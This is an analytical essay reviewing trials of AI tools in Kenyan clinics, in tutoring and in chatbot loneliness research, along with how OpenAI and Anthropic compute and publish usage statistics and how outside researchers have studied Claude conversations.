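OpenAI presented its partnership with Penda Health as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them. Their first study found that clinicians made fewer errors when they had AI Consult. The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in treatment failure, and its details help explain why better records do not necessarily make patients healthier.

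The team randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers treat most of Penda's patients and train for three years instead of taking a medical degree. Randomising by visit would have made the tool's effect harder to measure, because a clinician who had read its advice about one child's fever would still remember it when treating the next child without the tool.

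One disadvantage was that patients were split very unevenly between the two groups at some clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. This may explain why the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool even though the adjusted odds of failure were lower. For example, the tool might cut failures from 1% to 0.8% at a clinic with easy cases and from 3% to 2.5% at one with difficult cases. If 80% of the patients with the tool attend the clinic with difficult cases and 80% of the patients without it attend the other clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.2% with the tool and 1.4% without, even though the tool reduced failures at both.

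In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of 16 clinics, though each estimate was very uncertain. The adjusted figure is therefore a better guide than the raw one, but its margin of error still includes zero benefit.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most serious warnings, and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, which would limit how much the tool could help patients. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

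Reviewers rated the recorded care better with the tool, but the team found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. These results make the improvement in care look less certain than the overall ratings suggest, although some of the comparisons involved very few patients. For example, only 59 people in the whole trial received a malaria drug.

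The 14-day limit could also have made the trial miss a benefit. Michigan Public reports that a clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, the child might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure. This is a single anecdote, and a longer follow-up could show how often such cases occur.

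Twenty-seven patients went to hospital and six died during the trial. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) led with the clinicians' decisions, whereas the journal article led with treatment failure. Both descriptions are accurate, but clinicians' decisions fall under the third of CGD's levels and treatment failure under the fourth.

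### ChatGPT and loneliness

Loneliness is harder to measure than outcomes that appear in pupils' tests or patients' records. A lab that wants people to enjoy its chatbot also has a stake in the result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

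Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining one of three versions of ChatGPT with one of three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one had a neutral, professional voice, and one had a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some participants chose their own topics, some were given a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some were given an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

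On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might be responsible. The trial can compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but it cannot compare using it with not using it, which is the comparison a worried parent or health official would probably want.

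After adjustment for usage time, people who used the voice versions ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The differences were small, at an estimated 0.03 and 0.04 points for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. The advantages faded with long daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable text users. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation.

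Randomisation had made the groups similar, but the adjustment for time partly undoes this because the version of ChatGPT affected how long people talked. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. A comparison of two people who each talked for five minutes may therefore match a fairly unenthusiastic voice user with a keen text user.

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use. However, the study did not randomise how long people talked beyond the daily minimum. It accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lonely people just talk more. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become both lonelier and more talkative. The result is a good reason to study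 heavy users, but it does not establish that heavy use harms them.

Few participants were heavy users. Average use was about five minutes a day, and the highest was 28 minutes. The average age was 40, and most participants had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. The trial therefore provides little evidence about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

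Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for such users in OpenAI's own data in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The researchers were the same, but OpenAI staff led this study. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

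In an initial comparison, most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial suggests that voice doesn't make people emotionally attached, since people randomly assigned to it were, if anything, slightly less dependent. A likely explanation for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so other labs could run the same check on their own users.

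### Two tutors that students seldom used

Two trials in which students could largely ignore the AI contrast with the Sierra Leone result. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial mathematics in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Some grades in each school were randomly chosen to practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers.

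Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the tutor caused much of this gain. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, compared with 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms in an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI. In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison pupils used other mathematics software.

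Almost all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Many messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, with no detectable change in how often pupils wrote. The programme may still be worth buying, because it cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs thousands.

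Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14 SD in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is an estimate for pupils who took part for a full year. The estimate is legitimate, but it comes from the second year, when the programme worked better, and it would be too high if pupils kept some benefit after leaving the remedial sessions. Khan also says Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study, although it did supply the usage data.

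The University of Maryland's provost asked for a study before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomised 30 instructors with 2,379 students. Half the instructors added the assistant, which used GPT-4o and their own course materials, to their course websites. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower.

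These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of students with access tried the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of answering them directly. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower. If the whole loss came from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by almost 2 SD on average, enough to move an average student to about the 3rd percentile. A single session before an exam is very unlikely to cause a drop that large.

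The assistant might have affected non-users in some other way, for example if instructors with access to it ran their courses differently. The result could also be due to chance, since with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers on one side could shift the average. Grades are also less comparable than scores on a shared test, and the result for all courses was statistically weak. Maryland had good reason to delay a launch after such a result, but the trial is poor evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, because very little tutoring took place.

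In contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that learning rose by 0.26 SD at the class level when instructors built their own AI tools for problems in their classes, mostly in applied science and technology. The gain was almost the same as in Sierra Leone, a very different setting.

A plausible explanation is that AI helps when a teacher builds it into lessons and does little when students have to seek it out. This fits the usage records well, but the trials also differ in country, age group, subject and what the comparison classes did. Oreopoulos and Low describe a small experiment that comes closer to testing the explanation. In one class, they randomised both access to an AI tutor and whether pupils had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help improved the pupils' next answer, but its effect on a test a week later was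 small and uncertain. Requiring pupils to use a tutor may therefore be necessary but not enough.

### Time, authorship and transfer

The Kenyan, loneliness and Maryland trials all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the Kenyan and Maryland results came out. Poor answers, the problem a newer model would help with most, don't seem to have been the main problem. Kenyan clinicians disregarded advice that experts considered sound, and students in Tennessee and Maryland seldom asked for any. These findings may still apply to newer models, unless those models are much better at getting people to engage.

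Google dealt with the problem by letting the model change during the trial. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, as pupils at any school using the app would have done. As a result, researchers cannot tell how much each model contributed.

The trials' short length is a more serious weakness because a better model would not fix it. The three trials of lab models followed people for two to nine weeks. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that the gain in test scores from AI access faded, so an effect measured in the last week of a course may overstate the lasting gain. Harms can also take time to appear. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on a tool for years could lose some of their own skill, which a three-month trial could not detect.

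Lab employees helped write up the Sierra Leone trial, the loneliness trial and the first Penda study. Their involvement has not always led to flattering results, since OpenAI put its name to a warning about heavy use of its own product. The larger risk is that a lab publishes only its successes. Google is running trials of Guided Learning in several countries and has promised to report on each as it goes. It registers the trials in advance, so outsiders will be able to notice if a report never appears.

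Even an honest, well-run trial may not predict what happens elsewhere. In Port Loko, EducAid stationed a monitor at each of the 12 schools for the whole trial to charge the tablets, fix technical faults and report cancelled lessons. If a ministry handed out tablets without that help, pupils might get far fewer than 12 hours with Gemini and gain less from it.

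## Usage statistics that labs publish

The trials covered thousands of people, but chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and only the labs have records of what those users ask. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish regular statistics from their usage logs. The percentages are easy to misread because each one depends on what the lab excluded before counting.

### From a conversation to a percentage

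*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produces statistics from ChatGPT messages, such as an office worker's request to rewrite an angry complaint to the personnel department. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at OpenAI, and three of those six also had a university affiliation. The seventh was the Harvard economist David Deming.

The worker's complaint first has to be included in a random sample. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day. OpenAI now samples one million messages a month for its regular statistics, which would be about one in 79,000 at the June 2025 volume. The complaint cannot be selected if the worker wrote it on an employer's account, deleted the conversation or refused to let OpenAI train models on it.

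If OpenAI selects the message, a program removes personal details and a language model then classifies it, without any researcher reading it. The model also receives up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. The classification uses fixed questions, such as whether the message seems likely to be part of someone's work, what its topic is, and whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is just expressing a feeling.

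The model also matches the message to O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET describes work at several levels of detail, including 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones, such as "making decisions and solving problems". *How People Use ChatGPT* used the intermediate list, then added up the results under the general headings.

Other companies use the same database differently. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Microsoft matched about 200,000 Copilot conversations to the intermediate list, while Anthropic sorted about a million Claude conversations into its own hierarchy of O*NET's more specific tasks. Readers therefore can't compare the companies' results without some conversion.

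Finally, OpenAI counts the messages in each group, hides very small groups and adds a little random noise to each count. This last technique, differential privacy, makes it hard to work out from the published tables whether any particular message was in the data. The noise depends on how much one message could change the tables. For the first version of these statistics, OpenAI calculated that a message could affect at most 21 tables and count for at most 1.5 messages in each, because of weights that correct for uneven sampling between days. The largest possible change was therefore:

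√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI then chose a "privacy budget", written ε, of 2. This means, roughly, that including the worker's complaint can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. A smaller budget means more noise and more privacy. The guarantee applies to single messages, so it is weaker for someone who sends hundreds about the same illness, though very few of those would get into such a small sample.

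Noise barely affects counts for large groups but can distort counts for small ones. Adding 20 messages would raise a count of 40,000 by 0.05% and a count of 150 by 13%.

Misclassification is a bigger problem than sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. With a million messages, the sampling error for a share of about 32% is only around 0.1 percentage points either way. But suppose the model correctly labels 90% of work messages and wrongly labels 10% of the others as work. If the true share of work fell from 50% to 25%, the published share would fall from 50% to 30%, and readers would underestimate the change.

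Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. They report that the model's labels correlated highly with people's, and they released classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages so that others can look for mistakes. However, the WildChat conversations came from free chatbots on Hugging Face, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that people who found the chatbots there were more technical than the average user. The classifiers could therefore be less accurate on other people's messages.

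Anthropic's staff read some conversations to check the method for the company's first study of this kind. Chatterji and colleagues put the number at 200, half flagged for review and half chosen at random. The sample was small, but it came from actual Claude users. OpenAI's test was less direct because it gave its users more privacy.

### The ChatGPT figures of 2025

*How People Use ChatGPT* appeared in September 2025. Its main sample was one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, banned or deactivated accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of having their data used for training.

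Because the researchers took one message per conversation, their results may understate whatever people do in long conversations. Suppose someone exchanges forty messages with ChatGPT about a piece of code and asks ten one-line questions about cooking, each in a separate conversation. Code makes up 80% of that person's messages but only one of the eleven conversations. The researchers weighted each day to match total message volume, but as they describe the method, a long conversation still had no better chance of selection than a short one on the same day.

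The best-known result was that the share of ChatGPT messages about work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. People who had joined early also moved towards personal use, so new users were not the main cause of the shift.

An earlier ranking of AI uses, compiled from online posts and articles, had put therapy and companionship first, but Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Their sample is much better for measuring how common each use is. Still, 1.9% of June 2025's volume is about 50 million messages a day.

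Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's sample, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's count. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's figure is a share of all messages, only about a third of which were for work. Even if every programming message had been for work, programming would have made up only about 13% of work messages (4.2 divided by 0.33). The rest of the gap is probably because Claude attracted more programmers, as Chatterji and colleagues also suspected.

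OpenAI also tried to measure satisfaction by having a model look for signs of it in the user's next message. By July 2025, exchanges classified as good were more than four times as common as those classified as bad. This is weak evidence that the answers were good, because someone who receives fluent but wrong tax advice may still say thank you. OpenAI also did not publish the instructions for this classifier, although it published those for the others.

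### OpenAI Signals

In February 2026, OpenAI began publishing usage updates called Signals. It presented them as a reference point for policymakers, employers, teachers and workers, who otherwise had to rely on anecdotes. The first release used 100,000 messages a month. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) contains the current data, published on 26 October under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution.

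Rijo (2026) covered this version in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, written for PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising. Work fell from 51.6% of messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Writing, once the main use, fell from 34.1% to 21.4% over the same period.

The 27% in the 2025 paper and the 32.2% in Signals aren't comparable, because OpenAI enlarged the sample to a million messages a month and recalculated the earlier months. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that work has recovered, and within Signals its share has fallen. By September 2026, the largest topic was practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, puts practical guidance at 28.1%.

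The same article puts coding help at 4.6%, down from 2024. This drop doesn't show that people write less code with AI, because the data leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all use of the models through other companies' software. A programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex disappears from the statistics, even if they use AI more than before. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

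This gap will probably grow as more people hand whole tasks to agents. Deming, who worked on both the paper and Signals, has said that chatbots "may already be yesterday's technology". If he is right, the most detailed public statistics on AI use cover a product that is becoming less important.

#### The release on work activities

The October data also break work down in more detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 of O*NET's intermediate activities, such as preparing teaching materials and analysing business data, in nearly 100 countries. OpenAI invites researchers to combine the figures with other economic data. A labour economist could, for example, compare a country's use of ChatGPT for programming with its hiring of programmers.

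*Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of American work messages in the first quarter of 2026, and 19.4% of German ones. Over a year, giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages, while working with computers fell from 11.7% to 6.7%, perhaps because programmers had moved to other tools.

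Work use is also becoming less concentrated in a few activities. In early 2025, the top ten activities made up 56.0% of work messages, on average, across the 74 countries that OpenAI could follow throughout. By the third quarter of 2026, their share had fallen to 51.1%. This is more informative than the figure for decisions, because "making decisions and solving problems" could describe almost any question somebody asks at work. Nobody can tell from the logs whether a manager who asked ChatGPT to compare two suppliers left the decision to it or ignored the answer.

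Surveys suggest this vagueness is a general fault of chat logs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and concluded that statistics from logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities. Deming also co-wrote that paper, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

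Anthropic started its own series, the Economic Index, earlier in 2025. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) matched conversations to tasks in O*NET using Anthropic Insights, a system in which Claude reads the conversations and staff see grouped results. The study kept only conversations that possibly involved an occupational task. This was reasonable for a study of work, but many readers took the results as a description of everything people do with Claude.

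Later editions report more about personal use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises two of them. In a sample from February 2026, personal use had risen to 42% of conversations on Claude's website and coursework had fallen to 12%, which leaves 46% for work if there are no other categories. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations, so people still used Claude much more for technical tasks than they used ChatGPT.

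A fair comparison with ChatGPT has to treat coursework the same way. OpenAI's classifier labels a message as work only if it is likely to be part of someone's job, so schoolwork presumably counts as non-work. If coursework is counted as non-work for Claude too, non-work use was 54% for Claude in February 2026 and 67.8% for ChatGPT in September. The months differ, and Anthropic counts conversations rather than messages, but the gap is large enough that work probably does make up a larger share of Claude use.

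Use of Claude has also become less concentrated, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of conversations to 19%. These percentages are much lower than OpenAI's because Anthropic divides tasks into much finer categories, not because Claude's users are more varied. Both companies found the same trend using methods they built separately, which is decent evidence that it is real.

The June 2026 edition looked at what people got from Claude in chat and in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Claude produced an "artifact" in 93% of conversations, under a broad definition that includes explanations and guidance as well as documents and code. The most common artifact was an explanation, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. These separate figures are a better guide than the 93% to how often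 Claude produces something a colleague could use.

### An independent check

In August 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, the Data Provenance Initiative and other institutions released the AI Observatory, a public alternative to the companies' statistics. Shayne Longpre and Anka Reuel led the work, which is described in *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*. According to Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the researchers pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. The conversations contain 85,633 turns, each a user's message and the reply, and come from about 5,000 people using 52 models.

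Having their own data let the researchers apply a company's method and look at what it removed. They found that Anthropic's method would set aside 48% of the turns because they were not about work. This matters for anyone who quotes an Economic Index percentage from the work-only data. Suppose a category makes up 39% of the turns that remain. As a share of everything people did, and assuming none of the discarded turns belong to it, the category is:

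0.39 × 0.52 ≈ 0.20

About 44,500 of the Observatory's turns would pass the filter, and about 17,400 of those, or 39%, would fall in the category. That percentage is correct for the filtered turns, but a newspaper that reported it as a share of AI use would nearly double the true figure of 20%.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* concludes that, excluding generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of work messages concern tasks that normally belong to another occupation, as when a salesperson analyses data. The share of all work messages is smaller.

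The Observatory can't replace the labs' statistics, because its sample is small, old and self-selected. Each month, OpenAI samples about forty times as many messages as the Observatory has conversations in total. The Observatory's conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before many people used agents. More importantly, people agreed to share them, and someone who knows that researchers will read a conversation may not paste in a confidential contract or describe a failing marriage.

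The choice of dataset also has a large effect. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the Observatory's categories to English conversations from three public collections. WildChat is the one that OpenAI used for validation, LMSYS comes largely from a website where people compare models, and ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations users chose to post.

| Share of conversations that include the topic | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
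|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Adult and illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

A conversation can have several topics, so the columns don't add up to 100%. People rarely post their adult conversations, and those testing an anonymous model ask it for things they shouldn't, so a pooled figure for any of these topics depends on how many conversations each dataset contributes. In the same study, a program trained to identify a conversation's source from the user's side alone could tell a later release of WildChat from LMSYS 85% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Pooling such collections doesn't make them representative, because nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles ordinary use.

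The Observatory is therefore more useful for testing methods than for estimating how people use AI. The 48% figure may not hold for Claude's real users, but the filter very likely removes a large share of their conversations too. Anthropic's later figures support this, since personal use and coursework together made up more than half of conversations.

### Who decides what the public sees

The Observatory's leaders object to more than filters. Guo reports that researchers think AI companies release only the data they want the public to see, and Reuel told Guo that there was "no independent source to corroborate it". Longpre made the milder complaint that no single company's report gives the whole picture.

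The labs reply that conversations are private. OpenAI (2026) says that Signals shares "patterns, not people" by using automated classification, minimum group sizes and noise. Privacy is a strong argument against publishing conversations, even with names removed, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and personal details can identify them.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding a total. OpenAI's classifier sorts messages into 23 detailed labels, one of which covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, but the Signals files group these labels into seven topics. A health ministry can learn how many messages ask for practical guidance, but not how many of those concern health. OpenAI hides groups of 100 messages or fewer, but a label with 1% of the sample would contain 10,000 messages a month, so OpenAI could publish its total without exposing anyone. OpenAI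 published a detailed breakdown in the 2025 paper.

The statistics also include little about harm. The same privacy methods would work for counting users in distress or cases of dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI's study of emotional use shows that the company can search for such things. Caution may be justified, because a classifier for distress makes mistakes and a headline would omit them, but OpenAI could address that concern about accuracy by publishing the error rate.

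OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people see ChatGPT. Rijo points out that it sells ads shown to users of the Free and Go plans, who ask about work least. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask which results OpenAI calculated but did not publish. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make the published numbers wrong, and a falling share of work-related messages is not ideal publicity for a company that sells to businesses.

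Some of the researchers seem to have had similar worries. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, the second author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, was one of those who left. According to Wired, he described in a parting message a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI replied that the team's analysis is rigorous and covers possible disruption as well as benefits.

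Outsiders can't judge this dispute from what OpenAI has published since, because the dispute is about unpublished findings, and a company can publish a great deal and still avoid awkward questions. OpenAI's website lists ten reports from May to September 2026, and the October data are more detailed than anything before them. Signals, which reuses the classifier instructions from the 2025 paper, still lists Cunningham as an author.

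A lab could answer much of the criticism without releasing any conversations. It could announce in advance which statistics it will publish, as Google did with its trials of Gemini, so that readers would notice if one were missing. It could also let outsiders choose some of the questions, as Anthropic has done. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, outside researchers chose their own questions about Claude's usage data, while Anthropic ran the analyses and reviewed every result before releasing it.

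## Outside studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers began in February 2026 and involved three teams: the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 private conversations that the researchers never saw. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data. That is plausible because, although MIT researchers had worked on OpenAI's study of emotional conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI staff led it.

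Before the pilot, outsiders had to rely on the statistics that labs chose to publish or on public conversations like those in the AI Observatory.

### How Anthropic Insights works

All three studies used Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic has compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who they are.

A researcher starts by writing facets, which are questions about each conversation in a sample. In an open-ended facet, the researcher might ask Claude what task the user is working on, and Claude might answer that the user is drafting a complaint to a landlord about a broken boiler. In a multiple-choice facet, the researcher might ask Claude whether the user's frustration is low, medium or high. An ordinary program can answer some facets without Claude, such as how many messages a conversation contains.

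The tool then converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called K-means groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. Claude writes a name and short description for each cluster, such as "resolve disputes with landlords". For multiple-choice and numerical facets, the tool counts the answers.

Finally, the tool removes or merges clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. The account limit is necessary because one person could have hundreds of conversations about the same boiler. The researcher receives the descriptions, the size of each cluster and tables that combine facets. The tables might show that 2% of conversations were about landlords and that users were highly frustrated in 30% of those.

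### From proposal to write-up

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how each study proceeded. The teams first received a guide to the tool and signed a collaboration agreement. They then submitted their research questions and a configuration (the full set of facets and settings). Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped them rephrase their questions so the tool could handle them. Anthropic says it considered legal risks at this stage but did not steer the teams away from unflattering results.

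The teams next did a trial run on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations themselves. They could then revise their questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them.

The main runs used conversations from April and May 2026, all from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, and METR received results from about 250,000 in Claude Code. METR's sample included only conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model so METR could compare the two periods.

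Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sending it to the research teams. The teams then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up. Anthropic checked the write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to descriptions of how the tool works. It has released the results the teams received, so anyone can repeat their calculations.

The trial on WildChat was the weakest step. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, but outside teams could not do this with Claude data because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude.ai does, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one facet from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled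 Claude.

### Errors the tool can make

Claude answers whatever question it receives about a conversation, even when the conversation contains no evidence either way. In Anthropic's example of a facet about people's attitude to running, someone who asks for book recommendations might end up in a cluster of people who dislike running, because reading is a stationary activity. The error is more serious when the facet is about harm. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each of 1,000 conversations, the tool will report 1,000 faults even if Claude did nothing wrong in 950 of them. Researchers can largely prevent this by offering "nothing notable" as an answer or by first selecting the conversations that contain a problem.

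Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they were. The tool's instructions to Claude slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because Anthropic also uses the tool to find misuse. Claude's own habits add to the effect. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore warns against using cluster descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

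Cluster sizes are also uncertain. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and small differences in Claude's wording can split one topic into several. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster per facet. When Anthropic checked the original tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. This low error rate applies only to facets about topics. Anthropic had not validated facets about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which two of the three teams wanted to study.

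Multiple-choice facets avoid the problems with clusters, and Anthropic recommends them for measuring how common something is. They still depend on Claude's judgement of each conversation.

### Stanford: consequential work

Of the three teams, only Stanford's has a full paper. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May to find out what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where the collaboration goes wrong.

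To measure a task's stakes, the researchers had Claude consider how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude then chose one of four levels, or "not applicable" if the conversation had no task with clear stakes.

| Level | Example from the instructions to Claude | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% |
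| Operational | A draft presentation for one's own team | 24% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% |

The top two levels add up to 56%, which is the best-known result of the pilot. Anthropic's announcement describes it as over half of Claude conversations, but that is wrong. Another 34% of conversations had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is:

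0.56 × 0.66 ≈ 0.37

Slightly more than a third of conversations therefore involved consequential or high-stakes work. This challenges earlier research suggesting that people mostly give AI tasks for which they won't be held accountable. However, "consequential" covers fairly routine office work, such as a quarterly report to management. About 8% of all conversations were high-stakes, and a separate facet, a direct question to Claude about high-stakes tasks, gave 7.8%. This agreement shows that Claude was consistent, though it could have made the same mistakes both times.

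Shao and colleagues also scored the levels from 0 to 3 and calculated an average for each subject. The average across all subjects, calculated from the published shares, is 1.48 (0.24 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 + 0.12 × 3). Legal and financial guidance scored highest, at 2.14, and coursework lowest, at 1.06. Personal health and lifestyle scored only 1.19, probably as much because of the scale as the conversations themselves. The scale takes into account whether other people will see the result, and the instructions exclude question-and-answer exchanges that produce no document or other output. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine could have more at stake than someone who writes to a client, but their conversation could score lower or not be scored at all.

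#### Control, learning and friction

The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude did most or all of the work alone in 18%. The shares varied greatly by task. Claude worked largely alone in 59% of conversations about creating presentations but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. The sample covered chatbot conversations but not Claude Code or Cowork, where people hand over longer tasks, so the figures probably overstate how much control people keep across all of Anthropic's products.

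People also put more effort into important tasks. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. Users substantially reworked Claude's answer in 60% of consequential tasks but 52% of high-stakes ones, where more people asked Claude to explain its answer. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But asking for an explanation can be a sensible way to check a contract, and a person may edit the text or show it to a lawyer after the chat.

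Users seemed to want to learn or understand something in 70% of the sampled conversations. Claude taught in some way in 67% of those, or about 47% of the whole sample. Only 15% of the conversations in which Claude taught concerned academic work.

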